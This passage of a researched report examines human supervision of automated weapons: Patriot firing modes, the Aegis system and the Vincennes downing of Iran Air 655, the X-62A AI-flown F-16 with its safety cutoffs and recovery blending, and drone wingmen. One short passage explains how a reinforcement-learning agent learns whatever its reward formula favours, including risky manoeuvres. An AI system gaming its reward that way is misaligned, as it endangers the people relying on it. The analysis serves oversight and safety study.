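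Hawley also blames the order in which the Pentagon develops weapons. It writes detailed requirements, builds the system, tests it and then fields it, a sequence engineers call a waterfall. Most serious evaluation with operators happens near the end. If testers then find that people cannot supervise the system, there is rarely time or money to redesign it, and the problem is left to trainers. Hawley would prefer to let the requirements and design change as developers learn from working prototypes and expert users. Frequent changes bring their own difficulties, however. Patriot's software changed six times during the 1991 war, and the correction needed at Dhahran still arrived a day after the attack there.

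### When automatic fire is the better choice

Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary in a saturation attack, when an enemy launches more missiles at once than the operators can deal with. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each, the operator can examine only 12. If the system cannot fire without consent, the other eight get through. In such an attack, an operator who distrusts the machine and insists on checking every missile may cause more deaths than one who trusts it too much.

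Peacetime training can only partly prepare crews to choose between firing modes. They need to know when to change modes and have enough experience to recognise when the conditions that justified automatic fire have ended. In Iraq, the Army used a protocol suited to a heavy missile attack throughout a month in which Patriot engaged nine missiles. A commander who expected few missiles and many friendly flights could have required consent for each engagement, accepting some risk that a real missile would arrive before the crew could approve a shot.

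The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars, which would require rapid automatic fire against some targets and careful human judgment about others. One possible solution, allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, depends on the computer identifying targets correctly. The batteries that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

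## The Aegis ship defence system and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors to them, roughly as Patriot does on land. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew told the captain it was descending. Patriot's computers, by contrast, had lost or mislabelled their targets.

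### How Aegis tracks aircraft

The Aegis radar can follow many objects at once. The computer gives each object a track number and records its position, course, speed, altitude and any reply to an IFF interrogation. Operators in the ship's control room, the combat information centre, read these figures on small screens at their consoles. The captain and senior officers watch four large screens that show the tracks as symbols on a map.

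Aegis does not recognise types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and that that decision was still a matter for human judgment.

### Rules the captain sets in advance

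Before a fight, a captain can automate parts of this work with doctrine statements, which are stored rules that determine what the computer does with any track that meets certain conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes five kinds.

| Doctrine | What the computer does | What people do |
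|---|---|---|
| IFF | Interrogates aircraft in a set area | Interpret the replies |
| Identification | Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF | Can still identify tracks by hand |
| Drop-Track | Removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather | Set the criteria |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the operators | Must order each engagement |
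| Auto-Special | Fires at any target that meets the set conditions | Can stop the engagement |

Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, while Auto-Special puts a human on the loop, so a ship using Auto-Special is operating an autonomous weapon system.

Suppose a captain expects missiles that skim the sea and activates this rule (the numbers are invented):

**If a track is labelled hostile, is heading for the ship, is within 15 nautical miles, is below 500 feet and is faster than 500 knots, engage it.**

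The radar detects an object 18 miles away, flying at 100 feet and 560 knots, and an operator labels it hostile. It meets every condition of the rule except distance, so the rule has no effect for another 19 seconds. At 15 miles, the object is 96 seconds from the ship. Under Auto SM, the computer alerts the operators, and if they take 30 seconds to order an engagement, the object will be about ten miles away by then. Under Auto-Special, the ship begins the engagement immediately unless someone stops it.

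An airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots would fail two of these conditions, so the rule would not apply to it even if somebody had labelled it hostile. A friendly fighter flying home low and fast could meet all five if it was mislabelled. The captain can reduce this risk by narrowing the rule, but a narrower rule may miss a real missile. Unlike many commanders, a ship's captain is usually present when the rule takes effect and can change it.

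The stored rules on the Vincennes did not cause the attack. One rule, HIFASTTHR, labelled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots and at 55,000 feet or more, much faster and higher than an airliner can fly. A sailor labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" by hand, following a standing order that applied to every track from Iran. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later said he would have this order corrected. The ship had also activated alerts for inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and at 15 to 30 miles. The airliner flew through both bands, but the Department of Defense investigators found that no track had set off an alert, and they did not explain why.

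### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian small boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. The airliner left four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

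The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The table compares the ship's data tapes with events in the control room.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
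| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be commercial |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
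| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about four of these minutes. During that time one of his guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room.

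### Where the F-14 came from

Civilian and military aircraft both use IFF mode III, but only military aircraft use mode II. Flight 655 sent the mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. On a separate IFF display, an operator saw a mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared only once, and the main Aegis system did not attach it to the airliner's track.

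The investigators thought the operator had probably picked up a signal from a different aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but he had to move the range gate of his IFF display by hand, so the display was still showing replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals much further than normal, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airport. The gate was in the wrong place because the designers had not linked it to the selected track, whereas Patriot's range gate at Dhahran had shifted away from its target because of an arithmetical error.

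Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, where the label appeared beside the radar figures. An officer looking at the screen would have seen a colleague's guess displayed in the same way as a measurement.

### Where the falling altitude came from

The sailor who coordinated the air picture said he had reported the aircraft's altitude as falling at a range of 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. Three others supported his account, though perhaps not independently. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily. According to General Crist, the sailor could not have been reading from his own display, because it would have shown the altitude increasing.

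A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The investigators also thought that the operator might have called out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two columns on his screen. Distance falls as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would have produced a series of falling numbers. The evidence does not show which of these happened. The ship recorded its radio channels, but the list of taped channels does not include the internal circuit that carried these reports. Much of the account of the crew's actions therefore relies on memory, while the account of the system's actions comes from recorded data.

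Those memories were unreliable. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship's first full report gave the same figure. The investigators matched one of these recollections to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

### The reassigned track number

Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner and reported it over the ships' shared data link as 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474.

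Anyone on the Vincennes who used the old number after that would have seen data for the wrong aircraft. The investigators concluded that no "crossover" had occurred, because the link never gave one number to two aircraft at the same time. That does not rule out a human mistake. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was actually about 385. The similarity may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that the operator passed the figure to anyone.

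### The captain's decision

Headquarters had agreed that Rogers could fire if the aircraft ignored his warnings. He held fire past the 20-mile point because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. By ten miles, he believed he was running out of time. His missiles became less effective inside that distance, and an Iranian aircraft could launch a Maverick missile from 13 miles.

He also believed that the aircraft was ignoring him. The ship had sent warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The pilots, busy with their climb and with air traffic control, probably weren't listening to the international distress frequency. The ship had only one radio that could reach civilian controllers. The crew kept it on the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

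Rogers relied on an officer beside him whom he considered his best in air defence. That officer could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him but did not. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him to that position for the Gulf deployment, leaving a less experienced officer to run the ship's own air defence team. Crist thought this had removed a check on the team's reports.

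The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so anyone watching only those screens had to ask for it or look at a smaller display. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Reading this would have required very little of the officers' attention, and it might have exposed the error before Rogers fired.

The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Kahn and colleagues go further and say that the system identified the airliner as civilian, but Crowe's statement contradicts this. The system recorded a climb and a mode III code, both of which suggested an airliner, but military aircraft can also climb and send mode III codes.

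In the earlier example of the loitering munition, wrongful engagements came only from mistakes by the machine that the operator missed. On the Vincennes, people added a mistake to a mostly correct record, so the formula needs a second part:

**chance of a wrongful engagement = (machine wrong × people fail to correct it) + (machine right × people misread it)**

If a machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and its crew misses a fifth of those mistakes, the missed mistakes lead to 4 wrongful engagements in 1,000 cases. If the crew also misreads 1 per cent of the cases the machine gets right, that adds almost 10 more. These misreadings matter more as the machine becomes more accurate.

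### What the crew could have expected

In the month before the attack, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that learned from these challenges would expect any aircraft it challenged to be military.

Six civilian flights were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July. Iran had been flying about one F-14 patrol a day from the airport and, in early June, about two other fighter patrols a day. On an ordinary day, then, an aircraft taking off there was perhaps twice as likely to be an airliner as part of a fighter patrol. The gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April. But the crew had too little evidence to be as certain as it was.

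The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the same aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its course and the lack of radar signals. Two of his crew said that they had recognised a commercial flight, and another recalled people shouting about an airliner. The timeline records no message passing this on to the Vincennes. The Sides had older equipment, which suggests that the Vincennes did not need better radar to judge the aircraft correctly. However, comparing the two crews is unfair because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it.

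### Criticisms of the official account

The Pentagon's first account was wrong on several important points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had announced that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and had left its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing, was flying more slowly than he had said and was inside the corridor. John Buche, a diplomat interviewed in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), recalled that the government was in "full damage-control mode". Crowe then reviewed the investigation that had corrected him, so readers have reason to treat his conclusions with caution.

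His review also plays down the crew's mistakes. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false altitude reports had decided whether Rogers fired, while Crist wrote that the last one "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits the timing better, since Rogers fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. But Rogers had many other reasons to fire and might have done so without the reports.

Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He did not mention the investigators' finding that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle. That finding does not by itself make the ship's action unlawful, because the rules of engagement allowed pursuit in some circumstances, but any judgment about responsibility should consider it.

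Other critics object to the emphasis on individual sailors. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that blame moved from Aegis to its operators when the findings leaked. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. A 1992 thesis, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, explains the event through organisation and context instead of stress. The evidence supports part of this criticism. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but the design required operators to move a range gate by hand and did not show altitude on the main screen.

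Nobody faced disciplinary action. Crist had censured one person, whose name is blacked out, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an order to withdraw the censure.

### Research on decisions under stress

The investigators asked the Navy to study how stress affects crews on ships with complex systems. They also proposed that missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how people perform when overloaded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised psychological testing of Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

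In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which put teams of officers through simulated air defence problems. Researchers taught some teams to notice signs of strain in one another and to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and these teams did better than untrained ones. Researchers also built a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against a possible identification. This directly addressed the problem on the Vincennes, where the F-14 label had no list of contrary evidence beside it. Because the experiments took place in simulators, they do not show how many mistakes such training would prevent in combat.

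### Is the Navy more careful than the Army?

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot to show that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, with the Army favouring the system's decisions and the Navy favouring people's. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. On the Vincennes, the captain and his tactical action officer held the authority to fire.

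The evidence on training is weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual to show that the Navy teaches sailors to doubt the system. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who distrusted the equipment and followed this advice could still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado in 2003. Doubting the equipment protects such an aircraft only if the crew then looks for other evidence or holds its fire.

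The same manual tells sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which seems similar to the drills that critics blamed the Army for. In the Philippines, the Vincennes had practised against 17 attacking aircraft amid other air traffic, but its crew had told friend from foe mainly by an encrypted military IFF mode that airliners do not carry. The ship had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy sent it there at five days' notice.

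The Army and the Navy have not faced the same threat with the same system in war, so there has been no fair test of the two organisations. The threats they faced explain some of the difference between them. The Army's guidance justified automatic fire by the very short time available against ballistic missiles, whereas Rogers was facing an aircraft and could let it approach from 20 miles to about ten before deciding. The Navy also automates its defences against fast threats. Aegis has its Auto-Special doctrine, and one of the Vincennes's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode that day with a hold on firing.

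But the threat does not explain why, in 2003, the Army kept Patriot on settings designed for a heavy missile attack when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, or why Rogers's new seating plan removed a check on his air defence team. The threat is a good reason for both services to have an automatic mode, but organisation has more influence on whether a crew uses it at the right time and whether anyone checks the identification first. There have been too few mistaken shootdowns by either system to show which service is safer.

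### The USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Aegis ships have defended themselves and merchant vessels against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea since October 2023. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One interceptor destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other interceptor missed.

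The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, that the group lacked cohesion, and that people on the ship had not challenged the mistake forcefully enough. The captain decided to fire, so automatic fire did not cause the loss. The case is closer to the Vincennes than to the Patriot launch that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. But automatic fire relying on the same mistaken identification would not have protected the jets either.

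## Fighter aircraft flown by software: the X-62A and its successors

In September 2023 a computer program flew a modified F-16 fighter in mock dogfights against another F-16 flown by a human. A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each side tries to get behind the other. Safety pilots rode in the program's aircraft and could switch the program off. They were supervising the flying, whereas Patriot and Aegis crews supervise a machine's decisions about firing. When the two aircraft were closest, the safety pilots had about a second to step in.

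The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the flights under its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme's stated aim was to increase trust in combat autonomy, using dogfighting as the test problem, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

DARPA began in 2020 with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a knockout tournament between eight teams whose programs each flew a simulated F-16. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that the entries ranged from hand-written rules to programs that relied on machine learning throughout. DARPA chose the dogfight because pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot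 in all five simulated fights, though it had the advantage of receiving its opponent's exact position from the simulator.

The winning program had learned by reinforcement learning, which is very large-scale trial and error. At each moment, the program receives the state of the fight (positions, speeds and angles) and chooses a control movement. The simulator calculates what happens next, and a formula written by the engineers awards or deducts points. Training then adjusts the program's numerical settings to make the choices that earned more points more likely.

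The program learns whatever the formula rewards. Suppose it earns 1 point for each second behind its opponent and loses 100 points for hitting the ground. A low pass that gains 20 seconds but carries a 10 per cent risk of a crash is worth 20 − (0.1 × 100) = 10 points on average. A safe turn that gains 5 seconds is worth 5 points, so the program learns to make the low pass. If the engineers raise the penalty to 1,000 points, the low pass is worth −80 and the program learns to avoid it. If they forget to include a penalty for flying too close to the other aircraft, the formula gives the program no incentive to keep its distance.

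The 2021 paper describes an entry whose developers trained several policies, or learned ways of choosing actions, for different parts of a fight. A higher-level policy selected among them. This makes the program a little easier to analyse because engineers can see which policy was in use, but they still can't tell why it made each control movement.

### Putting limits around the software

In December 2022 the developers loaded their programs, called agents, into the X-62A (also known as VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over a few days.

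An agent can leave the aircraft's control surfaces to other software. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A in which a learned controller commanded engine power, roll rate and load factor (the force of a turn or pull-up, measured in g), and conventional flight software carried out the commands. On the real aircraft, a safety trip system can disengage an agent, and so can the safety pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trip system let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. Engineers do not have to prove that each new agent is safe if they have already shown that the aircraft will recover from whatever the agent does.

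A simple safety cutoff switches the agent off and flies a prepared recovery, which ends the manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a more gradual method, tested on the X-62A in September 2024, a year after the dogfights. Their system continually predicts whether the aircraft could still return to level flight without breaking a limit. As the aircraft nears the last point where it could, the system mixes more of the recovery manoeuvre into the commands.

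Suppose the limit is a floor of 10,000 feet, and the aircraft recovers from a dive with a steady upward acceleration of 80 feet per second squared. The height it needs is:

**height needed = (rate of descent)² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)**

At a descent of 200 feet a second, the aircraft needs 250 feet to recover, so it must start by 10,250 feet to stay above 10,000. At 400 feet a second, it needs 1,000 feet and must start by 11,000. A fixed boundary at 11,000 feet would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, while one at 10,250 feet would be too low for the faster descent.

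The system sets the mixture with a number, λ, that runs from 0 to 1. In its simplest form:

**command sent = (1 − λ) × command requested + λ × recovery command**

λ is 0 far from the floor, so the pilot or agent has full control. If the pilot commands 1 g and the recovery commands 5 g, the aircraft pulls 2 g when λ is 0.25. When λ reaches 1, the recovery has full control.

The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and location. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. This was a demanding test, but an agent may issue commands in patterns that no human pilot would. The 2024 simulation did use a learned controller, flying on a course towards another aircraft, but the controller's ordinary task was only to fly straight and level.

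The method also needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves and a limit that engineers can express in numbers, such as an altitude or a boundary on a map. A rule against attacking friendly aircraft is much harder to express this way, because the system would first have to know which aircraft were friendly.

### Twenty-one flights and 100,000 lines of code

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) is the most detailed official account. In the dogfights, the agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and then attacked nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed that distance in 1.1 seconds.

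The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of about 5,000 lines between flights. This shows how quickly the X-62A allowed engineers to correct and improve the agents. It also means that the software on the last flight was very different from the software on the first, so the flights were not repeated tests of the same system.

No safety pilot had to use the switch during the dogfights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that the agent followed all the peacetime training rules that keep mock fights safe. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while agents manoeuvred it against a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls, according to FlightGlobal.

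These results are encouraging, but there were too few flights to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had needed no intervention, which is more than Kohler claims, and the software had stayed the same throughout, an agent that needed intervention in 13 per cent of flights would have had about a one in 20 chance of producing that result. The pilots' record also does not show whether they could have intervened in time. A pilot who saw the agent hold its course too long would have had 1.1 seconds to recognise the mistake, press the switch and turn away.

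### From mock dogfights to live sensors

The X-62A's dogfights are much better evidence for the test method than for the agents' value in war. Most air combat now takes place beyond visual range rather than in dogfights. Pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles, and identifying the other aircraft is a large part of the problem. In the X-62A's fights, everyone knew in advance which aircraft was the opponent. Kohler's account also gives no score for the fights, so it does not show how well the agents fought. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that testing of AI in the air could begin.

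*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the X-62A work still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026 in a programme called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and fed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod.

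HAVE HEAT was a harder test than one with simulated data, because infrared data from a real aircraft can be noisy or incomplete. But the agent only had to reach the T-38, not work out whether it was an enemy. The T-38 also did not release flares or hide among other aircraft, as a hostile pilot might. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that a second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules and extra computing hardware intended to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by an operator.

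### How do you measure a pilot's trust?

A pilot who says he trusts an agent may still watch it constantly, so DARPA also assessed trust through behaviour and physical responses. In flights DARPA described in 2021, University of Iowa researchers fitted a small training jet with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses. The pilot sat in the back and managed a wider simulated battle on a screen while the aircraft dogfought. The researchers compared the time he spent on that task with the time he spent looking outside to check on the flying. No agent was connected to the controls. A second pilot in the front seat followed the program's instructions, so that the program seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the jet.

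The Test Pilot School later used a similar division of work when it measured how far pilots trusted an agent to dogfight while they concentrated on managing the battle, according to Defence Connect. The school held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators and planned further flights in the X-62A to calibrate trust. Kohler's announcement of the dogfights quotes DARPA's programme manager on the need to trust the algorithms, but gives no measurements of pilots' trust.

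Such measurements would need careful interpretation in any case. A racing heart may indicate distrust, but hard turns or a difficult fight can also cause it. A pilot who rarely looks up may trust the agent or be too busy to check it.

A pilot's trust in an agent can also be high but poorly judged. Suppose an agent proposes 100 manoeuvres, 90 good and 10 dangerous. The table compares three pilots who can accept or override each one.

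| Pilot | Manoeuvres accepted | Dangerous ones accepted | Good ones overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Accepts nine in ten after judging each | 90 | 2 | 2 |

The pilot who accepts everything has the highest trust and lets through every dangerous manoeuvre. The other two both accept 90 per cent, which matches the agent's reliability, yet one lets through 9 dangerous manoeuvres and the other only 2. Researchers who recorded only how often each pilot relied on the agent would give these two the same score. To tell the two pilots apart, the researchers would have to know which manoeuvres were dangerous and check whether each pilot relied on the agent less in those cases.

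The inquiries criticised the Patriot crews of 2003 for trusting their system too much. A programme that aims to increase pilots' trust could repeat the Army's mistake unless it also teaches them where the agent is weak. Frequent software updates make those weaknesses harder to teach.

### What the pilot commands and what the wingman decides

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside crewed fighters such as the F-35. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury, which first flew that October. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants at least 500 of the jets by 2032. It will use them mainly for air-to-air combat at first.

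On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to an Anduril statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft's software took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. Because the operator selected the target, the YFQ-44A was working as a semi-autonomous weapon system. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the operator was on the ground and that the software sought out the target. Anduril's statement does not say that the software did this, and the track could have come from another source.

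In the YFQ-44A's first live-fire test, the target existed only as data. The missile was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The test therefore checked the order, the data link and the launch, but not whether the missile would hit the right aircraft. In December 2025, according to Trevithick, a Turkish Kizilelma had already fired at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat had successfully engaged one with an AIM-120. Britain has since announced a similar programme, Storm Fighter.

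The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will stay in command at all times. It also quotes a general as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot approves the attack and the aircraft then chooses its path and the moment of launch.

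That arrangement leaves a gap between approval and launch. Suppose the aircraft needs 60 seconds to reach its firing position, and jamming cuts the radio link after 20. If a friendly aircraft crosses the area during the remaining 40 seconds, the pilot may see the danger but be unable to cancel the attack. Even with a perfect link, the pilot may have little information beyond a track on a screen, like the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado. The AIM-120, like the interceptor that killed Lieutenant White, steers with its own radar at the end of its flight.

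The pilot directing a drone may also be flying a fighter. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that an F-22 pilot had sent directions to a drone in flight that year through a cockpit interface. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* covers what was probably the same demonstration. The F-22 has one seat, so nobody else aboard can share the work, and how many drones one person can supervise is still unknown.

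Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines an Australian F-35A attacking air defences with the help of a group of Ghost Bat drones. When a new missile site appears, the drones recommend changing their formation and where they point their sensors. The F-35A's mission commander sets limits, allows the drones to make small manoeuvres on their own, and keeps the decision to use force. This division is sensible because software is good at tasks like positioning an aircraft to the nearest hundred metres. But the scenario is hypothetical, and the commander in it has time to weigh the recommendation. A pilot evading a missile might approve it without reading it.

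### Software from several suppliers

The Air Force wants to buy the aircraft from one company and the mission software from another. The aircraft's own flight software keeps it stable and carries out commands, while the mission software decides where to fly and how to cooperate with other aircraft. A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two exchange messages so that the Air Force can switch mission software suppliers without redesigning the aircraft. In February 2026, General Atomics announced a semi-autonomous YFQ-42A flight using another company's autonomy software (Chip.pl, *Rozbił się "Dark Merlin"*, 2026).

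Accounts differ on how many companies are competing. Novelly's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) reports six besides the two manufacturers, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports three. The two articles may describe different stages of the competition. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), citing the trade publication Inside Defense, names Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace as the chosen suppliers.

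Competition should help the Air Force replace weak software, but it multiplies the testing. If three suppliers each released four updates a year, testing every update on both aircraft would take 24 rounds. If each aircraft manufacturer also changed its flight software twice a year, testing every change with all three mission programs would add 12 more. Each round would include regression tests.

A common standard ensures that messages are compatible, but two programs that use it may still behave differently. Given the same order to protect a fighter, one program might keep its aircraft close beside the fighter and another might send its aircraft ten miles ahead. Testers may accept both. A pilot who has trained with the first program could mistake the second's normal behaviour for a fault, or expect protection that is not there.

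### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airfield in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. The company traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president says the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this prototype.

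Neither account blames the mission software or describes the autopilot as a learned program. The fault was in the autopilot, which is supposed to carry out commands reliably whether they come from a person or from software. Safety limits like those on the X-62A might not have helped, because an aircraft's weight and balance affect how quickly it can recover, and a limit calculated from the same wrong figures could also have been wrong. The X-62A's agents flew a proven type of fighter with pilots aboard, whereas the YFQ-42A had a new airframe, a new autopilot and no pilot aboard to take over.

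General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights. On 30 November the Air Force announced that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, which *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) calls a first for this kind of drone. Carrying missiles internally makes an aircraft harder for radar to detect. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital, so neither American design had yet fired at a real aircraft.

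## One operator, many machines: the DARPA swarm trials and the Navy's drone boats

A swarm is a group of drones or robots that exchange information and coordinate their movements, so a person can direct the group instead of steering each machine. US military leaders say they need swarms in the air and at sea to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, according to Reuters. In November 2021, DARPA tested whether one person could run about 100 small robots in a mock town, and the operators mostly managed. Between May and July 2025, the US Navy tested drone boats off California with worse results. Boats failed to carry out commands and stopped, one capsized the vessel towing it, and another ran into a stalled boat at high speed.

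### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

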